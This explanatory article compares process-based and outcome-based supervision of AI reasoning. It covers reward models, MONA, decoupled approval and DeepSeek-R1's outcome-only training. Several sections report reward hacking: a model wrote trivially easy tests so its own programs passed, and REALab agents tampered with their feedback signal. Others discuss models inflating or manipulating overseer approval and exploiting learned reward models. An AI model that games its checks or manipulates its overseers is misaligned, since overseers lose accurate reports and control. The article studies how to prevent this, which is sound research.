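# Process-based versus outcome-based supervision of AI reasoning

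## What it means to reward steps or results

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to an AI system that works through a problem in several steps. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on the quality of each step. The terms apply to any sequence of actions, including an agent's clicks in a web browser, but most research concerns language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

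Researchers disagree about whether to reward steps or results. Some want to reward the steps, because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. Others want to reward only the result, which is often easier to check. A third group wants no reward to depend on the written reasoning, so that people can keep reading it for signs of trouble. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that most popular training frameworks give one reward for the whole response.

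### How a model learns from reward

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A program generates new text by sampling, which means drawing one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Because the draws are random, one model can write many different solutions to the same problem, some right and some wrong. When the model reasons in writing, each line or short paragraph of a solution is a step, and the steps together form its trace, or chain of thought.

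Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores to change the model. The model attempts a problem, a person or a program gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

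Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under pure outcome supervision, every reward except the last is zero.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first large comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, includes a simple version of this. The DeepMind researchers sampled 96 solutions to each problem and threw away those with a wrong final answer, without checking the steps. They then trained the model to imitate the remaining solutions and repeated the cycle with the improved model.

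A few lines of code can check a final answer in arithmetic, but checking a line of reasoning has usually required a person, and a person cannot read the millions of lines that a training run produces. Developers therefore often train a second network, a reward model, to predict the judgement that a person or an answer key would give. The reward model can supply the reward while the policy trains, or it can rank finished solutions from a policy that is no longer being trained, so that the user sees only the highest-ranked one.

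The literature uses the same terms for supervising a policy and for supervising the reward model that judges its solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential OpenAI paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the policy fixed and used "process supervision" to refer to the labels that trained the reward model. Their experiments show which labels produce a reward model that judges solutions better. They deliberately left open whether a policy also learns better from that reward model.

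An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM), in the original sense, estimates the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities into a single score. One doubtful step can therefore give a whole solution a low score. For example, a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.162.

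### Twelve face masks

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. In one problem, a man called Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. The task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. A model that had learned only from final answers gave the correct answer, 12.

The solution's first line correctly multiplies three outings by two changes to get six masks a day. The second line has Tyrion going out "6 face masks every day", adds that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplies six by two. The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence around it is nonsense. Uesato and colleagues chose the example because it was bad, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens, but it clearly shows the difference between the two kinds of supervision.

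For outcome supervision, they compared the final answer with the answer key and copied the verdict onto every step. For process supervision, they asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. The rules give these labels:

| Line of the solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
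| 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day | correct | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

A reward model trained on the outcome column gets an example in which "2 days in a day" counts as good reasoning. A policy trained on the same label becomes more likely to write such lines.

The labels can also differ when a solution has correct steps but a wrong final answer. In another problem, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles back north and 110 miles south again, and the model must find the distance between its two homes. The model worked out all three distances correctly but then added them to get 446 miles, when it should have subtracted the northward leg to get 374. Outcome supervision marks every line of this solution incorrect, while process supervision marks three lines correct and the addition incorrect.

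Lightman and colleagues made the same point about information. If a solution is correct throughout, process and outcome supervision give the same information. If it contains a mistake and ends in a wrong answer, both show that there is a mistake, but only process supervision shows where it is.

### A spectrum between two poles

The vocabulary predates these experiments. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun described a spectrum of machine-learning systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. At the process end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. At the outcome end, an algorithm tunes the whole system at once to improve a final score.

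Their example from outside AI is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes succeeding, so they relied on process. They expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

A search engine can use outcome-based supervision, process-based supervision, or a mix of the two. In the outcome-based design, a network turns documents and queries into lists of numbers, and training adjusts the network until users rate the retrieved documents highly. In the process-based design, the builders first decide how a careful person would judge a search result. They break questions like "Is this page trustworthy?" into smaller ones like "Is its author an expert in the field?" and train a separate component to answer each. An intermediate design keeps those components and uses user ratings only to set the weight of each one.

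The training of an AI adviser on business decisions can vary in the same way. Training it on eventual returns favours decisions that look good in hindsight, while training it to imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor approves beforehand favours those that look good before the results are known. An intermediate approach could train the adviser to imitate approved decisions but use a prediction of long-term results to choose among options that look about equally good.

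MuZero looks process-based but isn't, because its training did not hold its components to the roles they appear to have. It is a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human games or built-in rules. It has three networks. The first turns the board into an internal state, the second takes a state and a move and produces the next state, and the third estimates how good a state is and which moves to try. Training adjusted all three together to increase reward and to be consistent with one another. It did not require the internal states to correspond to anything a player would recognise, so a person may not be able to inspect the second network as a model of the game, even though it looks like one.

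According to Ought, most real systems fall somewhere between purely process-based and purely outcome-based, and neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training keeps whatever weights make the whole network work. That seems right, so "process-based" is a matter of degree and of scale. A system can have steps that people understand and supervise one by one, while the computation inside each step remains opaque.

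### Three questions in one term

People easily misunderstand each other when they discuss process supervision. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes admits that he misunderstood what another writer meant by the phrase until after many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread. Part of the reason is that the term covers three choices that can vary independently: where the feedback attaches, what it judges, and who gives it.

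Feedback can be given on each step or only at the end, which is the contrast most people have in mind, but its placement doesn't settle what it measures or which steps it reinforces. In the face-mask table, every line has an outcome label, but all the labels repeat one fact about the last line. In ordinary RL, the policy learns to maximise the sum of present and future rewards, so a reward on step five also strengthens whatever earlier steps made it likely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that, for safety reasons, removes this link by setting γ to zero, so that each step is reinforced only by its own reward.

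What the feedback judges is the more important choice. It can judge whether a step is sound, or whether the step tends to lead to success. The two are easy to confuse because in mathematics they often go together: a wrong line usually produces a wrong answer. They come apart once developers compute step labels automatically. The common method takes a partial solution, samples K continuations from it (rollouts), and compares their final answers with the answer key. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two standard formulas:

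soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

With eight continuations, six of them successful, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Tyrion's nonsensical second line will score close to 1 because the trace already states that he uses 12 masks every two days, so nearly any continuation will end in 12. Conversely, a sound but difficult first step will score close to 0 if the model that writes the continuations is too weak to finish from there. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on noise in such labels, concludes that a reward model trained on them estimates how likely the completing model is to succeed from a given step, rather than whether the step is correct.

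A step score computed from success rates is therefore outcome supervision applied to each step, because its only outside information is whether final answers match the key. The score can still show where a solution starts to go wrong, but it cannot detect a bad step that leads to a correct answer.

The terms used in the literature obscure this distinction. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve "process reward model" (PRM) for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call models that predict eventual success value models. Many other researchers use "PRM" for both, as Gadetsky and colleagues point out. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls a hybrid an "outcome-driven process-based reward model". Readers therefore have to find out how the developers made the labels to know what a claim about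 PRMs refers to.

Human labels can also depend partly on where a step leads. The annotators who worked for Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it expressed something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label, partly for steps that are technically valid but a poor suggestion. It is hard to judge reasoning without some concern for where a step leads, since a step can be true but pointless. The important distinction is between predicting where a step will lead and observing what happened. In the method of Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer may estimate how useful an action will be but may not base the reward on what the action caused, which rules out labels computed from rollouts.

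Both step labels and final-answer labels can come from people or software, though early work mostly used human experts for the former and programs for the latter. Lightman and colleagues used one large reward model to supply both step labels and whole-solution labels to smaller reward models. Zhang and colleagues compared process reward models whose labels came from people, from a language model that read each step, and from rollouts. Gadetsky and colleagues derived their training signal from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step, without human step labels or an answer key. A person can also give outcome feedback by rating a finished answer without reading how the model got there.

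What the supervisor knows also matters. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a supervisor who has the correct answer from one who can judge the steps only by their own logic and consistency. The annotators in the DeepMind study had a reference solution, but a supervisor judging a thirty-year forecast would not.

### Imitation and written traces

Process supervision can use imitation instead of reward. Reppert and colleagues count both rewarding steps that people endorse and training a model to imitate steps that people have written. Uesato and colleagues likewise treat imitation of GSM8K's human-written solutions as process-based, because the model is trained to reproduce every line of the solution. If it were trained to produce only the final number, the same procedure would be outcome-based.

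The source of the solutions matters for the same reason. A model that imitates a teacher's written solutions learns from a person's view of good steps, while a model that imitates its own solutions, after a program has discarded those with wrong answers, learns from outcomes. The code that updates the network can be nearly identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the developers obtained and selected the data.

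Whether training is process-based depends on the feedback, not on whether the model writes out its steps. Every model in the DeepMind study wrote out its steps, including the one that gave Tyrion two days in a day, but the models received different feedback. Written steps do make process supervision practical, since people can read and mark sentences far more easily than a network's internal activations. But Uesato and colleagues warn that the sentences do not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network, and marking them does not show whether they do.

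## The case for rewarding the steps

Some researchers favour process supervision because they think it trains more accurate models, but the older argument for it is about safety. Advocates of this argument expect AI systems to become so good at earning high scores that a high score will no longer show that the work was good. They therefore want people to judge the work itself. Ought gives most of the credit for this idea to Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, and to Jonathan Uesato, the first author of the DeepMind study of word problems.

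Christiano's starting point, in 2014, was the "approval-directed" agent, which takes whichever action its supervisor would rate most highly. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later essay on the idea, gives honesty as an example: such an agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to. (IDA is the training scheme that Christiano proposed for building these agents.)

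This has led to four safety arguments, which concern the gaming of results, tampering with feedback, the legibility of steps, and tasks that produce no results to learn from. A person can accept one and reject the others, and each supports a slightly different kind of process supervision.

### Gaming the result

Ought argues that training on outcomes leads to gaming, and possibly to catastrophe. Its first premise is that nobody can specify an objective like "don't cause side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on a substitute, such as a user rating, which measures whether results seem good. Its second premise is that more capable systems get better at finding whatever raises the measure. If corrupting a sensor or an institution ever becomes an easier way to raise the measure than doing the job, a capable enough system will eventually do it.

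This could happen gradually, without any initial plan to deceive. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes imagines a system that happens to gain a little money or influence by improper means while working on a task. Nobody notices, the task goes better, and training reinforces the behaviour. The system then tries bolder and better-hidden versions, which training also reinforces.

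Developers can correct the measure whenever they catch a system gaming it, but Uesato and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this only works for gaming that people can detect, and that it tends to fix the most noticeable problems while leaving subtler ones. It also assumes that developers can repair the system without breaking it and before it causes serious harm.

Farquhar and colleagues produced this kind of gaming, known as reward hacking, in a two-step programming task. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

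Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and then simple programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues' own method, MONA, produced a model that earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. In another of their experiments, ordinary RL produced a model that relied on information its monitor was supposed to keep out of the decision.

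Both models in the programming task received the same reward for each step. The only difference was that ordinary RL also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program earned later. Rewarding steps is therefore not enough to prevent gaming if earlier steps are still credited with later rewards. The experiment doesn't show how common such gaming is in commercial training, because the researchers designed the task to reward gaming and told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

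### Tampering with the feedback

A system can also game its reward by changing the source of the feedback. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise the total satisfaction users report over time. Helping users raises the total, but so does nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Now suppose users rate each action separately and training reinforces an action only for its own rating. The assistant can still influence what users will want next month, but next month's ratings no longer affect the reward for today's action. Training therefore gives the assistant no reason to seek that influence.

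This leaves the possibility that an action corrupts its own rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, explain their solution by imagining an agent that describes each action to a supervisor and gets a rating before carrying it out. The action cannot corrupt that rating, because it hasn't happened yet. Waiting for a person at every step would be impractical, so decoupled approval gets a similar effect by chance. In each situation s, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one of them, and the supervisor rates the other, k, as a proposal. Training then uses the rating to make k more or less likely. The agent sees:

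observed rating = δ(s, k) + c

Here δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true rating of the proposal, and c is the amount the executed action added to the rating by tampering.

For example, suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the rating the agent sees. If the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, pressing the button gets 10 and the honest action gets 1, so the agent learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, an agent that presses the button half the time adds an average of 5 to the rating of either proposed action. The honest action then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so training favours the honest action.

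The general proof works in the same way. Let π(k|s) be the probability that the policy proposes k, and let ∇ log π(k|s) be the change to the network's weights that makes k more likely. The average update is:

E[ (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k|s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k|s) ] + E[c] × E[ ∇ log π(k|s) ]

The equation separates c from the rest because the policy draws the two actions independently. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the proposals must add up to 1, so the changes cancel out on average and only the true ratings remain.

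The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues built in 2020 to study tampering. An agent collects apples and receives feedback encoded as the distance between two blocks, which it can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
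|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL on true rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. Agents trained on approval tampered if they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but they didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. In a second version with a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut the tampering rate from 26% to 12%.

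The supervisor in this experiment was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was much more accurate and plentiful than a person's would be. The proof also assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all proposals equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. For instance, an assistant might persuade a user that persuasive messages are helpful, which would raise the ratings of those messages in particular. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder because it involves judging actions the agent never takes.

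### Gaming the approver

If training rewards approval, a system can learn to win approval it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They prove that an agent trained with their method has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward, including the approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by making a bad action look good. Byrnes expects the explanations a system gives its auditors to become more elaborate over time, then manipulative, and eventually false wherever the auditors cannot check them.

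Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in favour of process-based supervision in 2022. According to Byrnes, who tentatively agrees, Karnofsky replies that overselling one's proposals isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control. Overselling does seem less dangerous than a habit of seizing money or influence, though it could still do a lot of damage where people rely on the system's advice.

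Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect a trick within a single step more easily than a trick spread over several, and that developers can make the steps small enough to evaluate accurately. But single-step tricks are still possible, even in their programming task, where the model could write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's work, offers another reply. Supervisors would also train the agent to answer questions about its reasons in as much detail as they like. They would thoroughly audit a random sample of the answers and punish the agent severely if any of its justifications seemed subversive. This would catch many bad explanations, but it relies on supervisors recognising them, and the objection is that they may not be able to.

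### Approval that depends on results

Another objection is that approval still depends on expected results, because a sensible supervisor approves of steps that seem likely to work. Farquhar and colleagues allow supervisors to use predictions but not observed results, and rank several ways of giving approval by safety. In the safest, supervisors ask whether the action would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. In a looser and often more practical version, they predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. In the least safe, they wait for the final result and copy ordinary RL's calculation, which removes the safety benefit entirely.

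Predictions can also go wrong if the supervisor delegates them. For example, traders in a prediction market might foresee that a trick will earn a high reward and bid up the action without mentioning the trick. The supervisor would then approve the action without understanding why it scored well.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on rollouts from a frozen model, and reward hacking returned even though the agent learned from one step at a time. Step labels computed from rollouts may help train an accurate model, but they therefore lose much of the protection against reward hacking.

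Byrnes raises a problem that even careful predictions don't solve. To predict what supervisors will approve, a system needs expectations about the future, and it may develop preferences about the future too. In familiar situations those preferences would help it win approval, so training would strengthen them. In an unfamiliar situation the system might act on them against its supervisors' wishes, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results, while Byrnes considers it a massive unsolved problem.

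Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and warns that the analysis may not apply to language models. But Farquhar and colleagues also say their method only removes an incentive, and that a model might pursue a reward hack for reasons that did not come from its RL training.

### Steps that people can follow

People can only write or endorse steps they understand. Training on their examples and ratings makes such steps more common, so process supervision should select for legible reasoning. Outcome supervision reinforces any strategy that works, however obscure. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work of Lightman and colleagues, says process supervision has an important alignment benefit because it directly trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse.

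The same premise makes process supervision expensive. Uesato and colleagues note that training a system to lay out computer chips with outcome supervision requires measurements such as power consumption and chip area, while process supervision requires people who know in detail how to lay out a chip. Their evidence that outcome training makes reasoning less understandable is weak. When they further trained a model that had learned from human solutions, this time on final answers, its trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within the noise.

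Byrnes's first reaction was that the argument was "almost a shell game", because each written step is itself the outcome of a computation that nobody can see. Ought and Karnofsky answer this differently. Ought wants to limit the hidden computation between readable points, which would leave less room for a hidden plan.

In Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes describes it, the system could think for five hours in ways nobody can follow. It would have no access to people or the live internet while it thought, and auditors would judge a sample of its proposals before anyone carried them out. Training would reinforce only the thinking that led to the proposal under review. The legibility argument therefore supports Ought's version, while Karnofsky's depends mainly on the argument about tampering.

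A system with readable parts can still be hard to understand as a whole. One commenter on Ought's essay would find a network trained for a known outcome in a known environment easier to predict than an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. The commenter also thought developers could more easily generate inputs that make the network fail, and so guard against them. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better.

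The weakness in this view, as another comment on the essay points out, is that a system that has learned only to produce an outcome may misbehave in situations unlike those in its training. Knowing the training target helps to predict behaviour in familiar situations, but the safety case is mostly about unfamiliar ones. Still, the objection shows that someone has to check how the parts work together, as well as approving each one separately.

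### Tasks with no results to learn from

Outcome supervision relies on outcomes that are difficult or impossible to collect for tasks such as making a thirty-year forecast, choosing a government policy or doing theoretical research. The research lab Ought worries that AI will therefore improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations or inventing toxic molecules. People would then have powerful tools for causing change but weaker ones for deciding which changes are wise.

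Ought proposes breaking a long task into short steps that people can demonstrate or judge. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for example, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each one was a randomised trial with similar participants and a low risk of bias. It would discard the studies that failed and summarise the rest. If none remained, it would broaden the question and search again. A supervisor can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

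Ought thinks this argument and the one about gaming eventually become the same. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, they will either lack AI for most of the tasks they care about or have effective systems that pursue flawed substitutes for what people want.

Byrnes doubts that people can supervise a long project in this way. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. An auditor who hasn't followed the project cannot tell whether this is a useful question. Because the AI aims only for approval, the auditor must also be able to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar. That could take almost as much work as redoing the project.

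Requests for information are especially hard to judge. If the AI wants to spend $225 on a laser-safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the auditor cannot tell whether it is really unsure. The auditor can only reward requests that seem likely to resolve a plausible uncertainty. Byrnes concludes that advanced AI under this kind of supervision might achieve nothing significant, although it could have left the systems of 2023 no less capable, or even made them more capable.

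Farquhar and colleagues have a mathematical result on the other side. Suppose that the approval for each step equals the total reward that an expert could expect to collect by taking over afterwards. A model that always picks the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval will do at least as well as the expert from any situation s:

V_model(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

V is the expected total reward from that point on. At each step, the model makes the best choice available, assuming the expert will take over afterwards, so it does at least as well as the expert and can do better. The theorem shows that judging one step at a time doesn't in itself prevent good long-term performance. But the theorem assumes approval that is exactly right about every possible step, and Byrnes argues that a real auditor would often lack the context to give it.

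### The pull towards end-to-end training

Commercial pressure may favour outcome supervision even if the safety case for process supervision is right. Ought describes outcome-based training as an attractor, a state that systems tend to enter and stay in. Developers can start with parts that each have a clear job, then tune them together to improve one overall measure. Performance rises, but the parts drift from their original jobs until nobody can interpret them separately. By 2022, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and they worked much better.

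Ought hoped that process-based systems could be an attractor too. One component would review proposed changes and reject any that improved a measure but left another component without a clear role. Ought conceded that this would protect only individual systems and would need a fairly sharp distinction between clear and unclear roles.

A commenter asked why anyone running such a system would install the reviewer when they faced strong pressure to improve the measure. The commenter thought lower costs were a more likely reason for modular systems to win. For example, the maker of a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and share the cost of training them with many other users. Vision and movement would stay separate, but each network could still be trained with outcome-based supervision.

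Ought worked on process-based systems despite this pull because it thought developers would probably want them for high-stakes uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, and would be able to switch only if someone had already learned how to build them.

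## The case for rewarding only the result

In 2023, OpenAI presented step labels as a way to make models both more accurate and safer. By early 2025, the best-documented reasoning models (language models further trained to write a long trace before answering) were learning mainly from whether their final answers were right. One practical reason was that checking an answer often takes much less work than checking the steps. Some developers also think human methods limit what a model can discover, and end-to-end training had already beaten more structured methods in other areas of AI.

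### From step labels to final answers

OpenAI released o1, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used RL to teach o1 to reason in writing, but it did not publish the reward, so outsiders can only guess whether its earlier work on step labels contributed.

Two Chinese companies published more about their training methods in January 2025. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 model without a process reward model, a tree search or a value function (a network that predicts eventual success from a partial solution). DeepSeek released two models, R1-Zero and R1, with a detailed account of how it trained them, which later appeared in *Nature*.

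R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. OpenAI had reported 79.2% for o1. A developer could therefore match o1 in mathematics without a process reward model, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained o1 without one.

### A reward that a program can compute

R1-Zero comes close to pure outcome supervision. DeepSeek took a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and began RL at once, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The reward had two equally weighted parts:

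reward = accuracy + format

For math problems, the accuracy part of the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The format part rewards the model for putting its reasoning between two markers that separate it from the answer. Neither part depends on whether the reasoning makes sense.

| Type of problem | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final answer matches the reference |
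| Programming contests | 17,000 | The code passes hidden tests |
| Bug fixes | 8,000 | The corrected code passes its tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The model picks the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | The option or number is right |

For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and an algorithm called GRPO made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. After 10,400 updates to the network, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and the researchers took the most common answer. On the hardest problems in MATH, another set of competition questions, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

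These scores are no longer remarkable. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports 96.1% on the 2025 AIME for its own model and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But R1-Zero showed early on how well a model could perform when its reward ignored the content of its reasoning.

DeepSeek also decided against using learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or whole solutions, because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them during large-scale RL. It saw this happen when it trained R1 to be helpful in general conversation, where a learned reward model had to stand in for human preferences. The reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in that stage.

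A rule that compares two numbers gives a model much less to exploit, but automatic checks can still have gaps. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a paper on training a model to write code for graphics chips, warns that models can exploit these gaps without solving the task. Farquhar and colleagues' model did this by writing easy tests for its own programs.

A good checker can take some work to build. DeepSeek could not get the official tests for thousands of contest problems, so it had a language model write programs that generated new tests. DeepSeek discarded the tests that correct programs failed, then selected tests that caught incorrect programs.

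The same approach works outside mathematics and programming when answers have a standard form. *Minerva* (2026) trained models to analyse cyber threats, a field with standard identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses. A program extracts the model's answer and scores it from 0 to 1, with partial credit if, for example, only some of the labels are right. The training needed no learned reward model or human preference labels.

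### The cost of judging steps

The scale of R1-Zero's training shows why developers want to avoid human labels. Each update used 512 solutions, and the full run used about 5.3 million, some of them tens of thousands of words long. Even if a person could judge every step of a solution in one minute, which is very optimistic, judging all the solutions would take about 89,000 hours. The training run took 198 hours on 512 chips.

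DeepSeek estimates the chip rental cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at about $294,000 in total, not counting the base model. Having experts label even a small fraction of the solutions could have cost more.

Training a process reward model on a sample of human labels is affordable, but it brings back the learned judge that DeepSeek wanted to avoid. The argument from cost is therefore strongest when combined with the argument about reward hacking, because trustworthy step labels are too expensive and models can exploit the affordable ones.

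### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

Published papers usually leave out attempts that failed, as Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. DeepSeek included a section on its own "unsuccessful attempts", now in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, and it gives three reasons for dropping process reward models:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
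- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
- A learned step reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

Steps are harder to define in some subjects than in others. A line of algebra is a natural unit, and researchers who labelled steps in 2022 and 2023 were able to use lines of mathematical solutions. Step boundaries are less clear in a long trace where the model explores an idea, drops it and returns to it later.

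Such traces also make steps harder to judge. In explaining why it did not use a value function, DeepSeek notes that a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final reward. The same problem affects step scores based on predicted success. Human annotators also have to decide whether to count a mistake against a solution if the model later corrects it.

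The claim about reward hacking is the broadest and the least well supported. DeepSeek's discussion of process reward models includes no measurements, and the hacking it documents in detail involved the helpfulness model, which judged finished responses, so "inevitably" is too strong. DeepSeek says that its failures don't prove the approach cannot work, and that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions and can help guide a search. It concluded that in large-scale RL these benefits were small compared with the extra computation.

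DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. The model split its answers into parts, and a value network guided the search through possible continuations. But text has exponentially more continuations than a board game has moves. Limiting the number of branches could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value network accurate enough to keep improving the model.

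### Reasoning that nobody demonstrated

DeepSeek's more ambitious argument is that human reasoning is a poor template. A model that imitates people's solutions, it argues, can only be as good as its examples and cannot explore better ways of reasoning. People also tend to leave out of their written solutions the checks and second thoughts that helped them reach the answer. Moonshot took a similar view in its 2025 launch post for Kimi K2, writing that rewards free models "from the limits of human data" (quoted in DigitalOcean's *Post-training Agentic Models*, 2025).

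R1-Zero's behaviour gives this some support. Its traces grew much longer during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare in early traces, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after update 8,000. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, but accuracy rose over the same run, so at least some of the extra reasoning was probably useful.

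The base model may already have learned these habits before RL brought them out. DeepSeek acknowledges that it was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models.

To test whether the gains depended on copying o1's traces, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. This makes copying an unlikely explanation, though the model had still learned from human mathematics.

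R1's development doesn't show that human examples impose a fixed limit on performance either. DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of reasoning traces that human annotators and a language model had rewritten in a more natural style. The model then scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. RL raised its accuracy to 74.0%, and after further training R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero.

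The argument also applies more to imitation than to feedback on steps. A supervisor can approve a good step that no person would have thought of, as long as they can follow it. Process supervision would limit a model if the best reasoning were too strange or complicated for people to judge. Advocates of process supervision most want people to stay in control in that situation, so the two sides disagree about whether this limit is a drawback or a benefit.

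### Competition

Supporters of outcome supervision can also point to the success of end-to-end training in computer vision, language processing and games such as Go. If it works as well for reasoning, a company that insists on steps people can approve will fall behind one that doesn't.

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. R1 made even a small tax harder to justify, because DeepSeek published both the model and a recipe that competitors could copy. But the comparison with games is limited, because many tasks people want AI to do have no rules that settle whether it succeeded, as the rules of Go settle who won. Outcome-based training has worked very well where results are easy to check, but that doesn't show it is always the better method.

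### What developers have rewarded since

Later reports from Moonshot describe rewards that still depend mainly on results when a program can check them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes an agent that searches for information over many steps and learns from outcome rewards. If a run of T steps ends in a correct answer with reward r, step i receives:

r × γ^(T − i)

Here γ is between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, the first step would get 0.66 of the final reward in a correct five-step run, but only 0.14 in a correct twenty-step run. This encourages the agent to find shorter routes. Each step gets its own reward, but that reward depends only on the final result and the step's position, so this is still outcome supervision.

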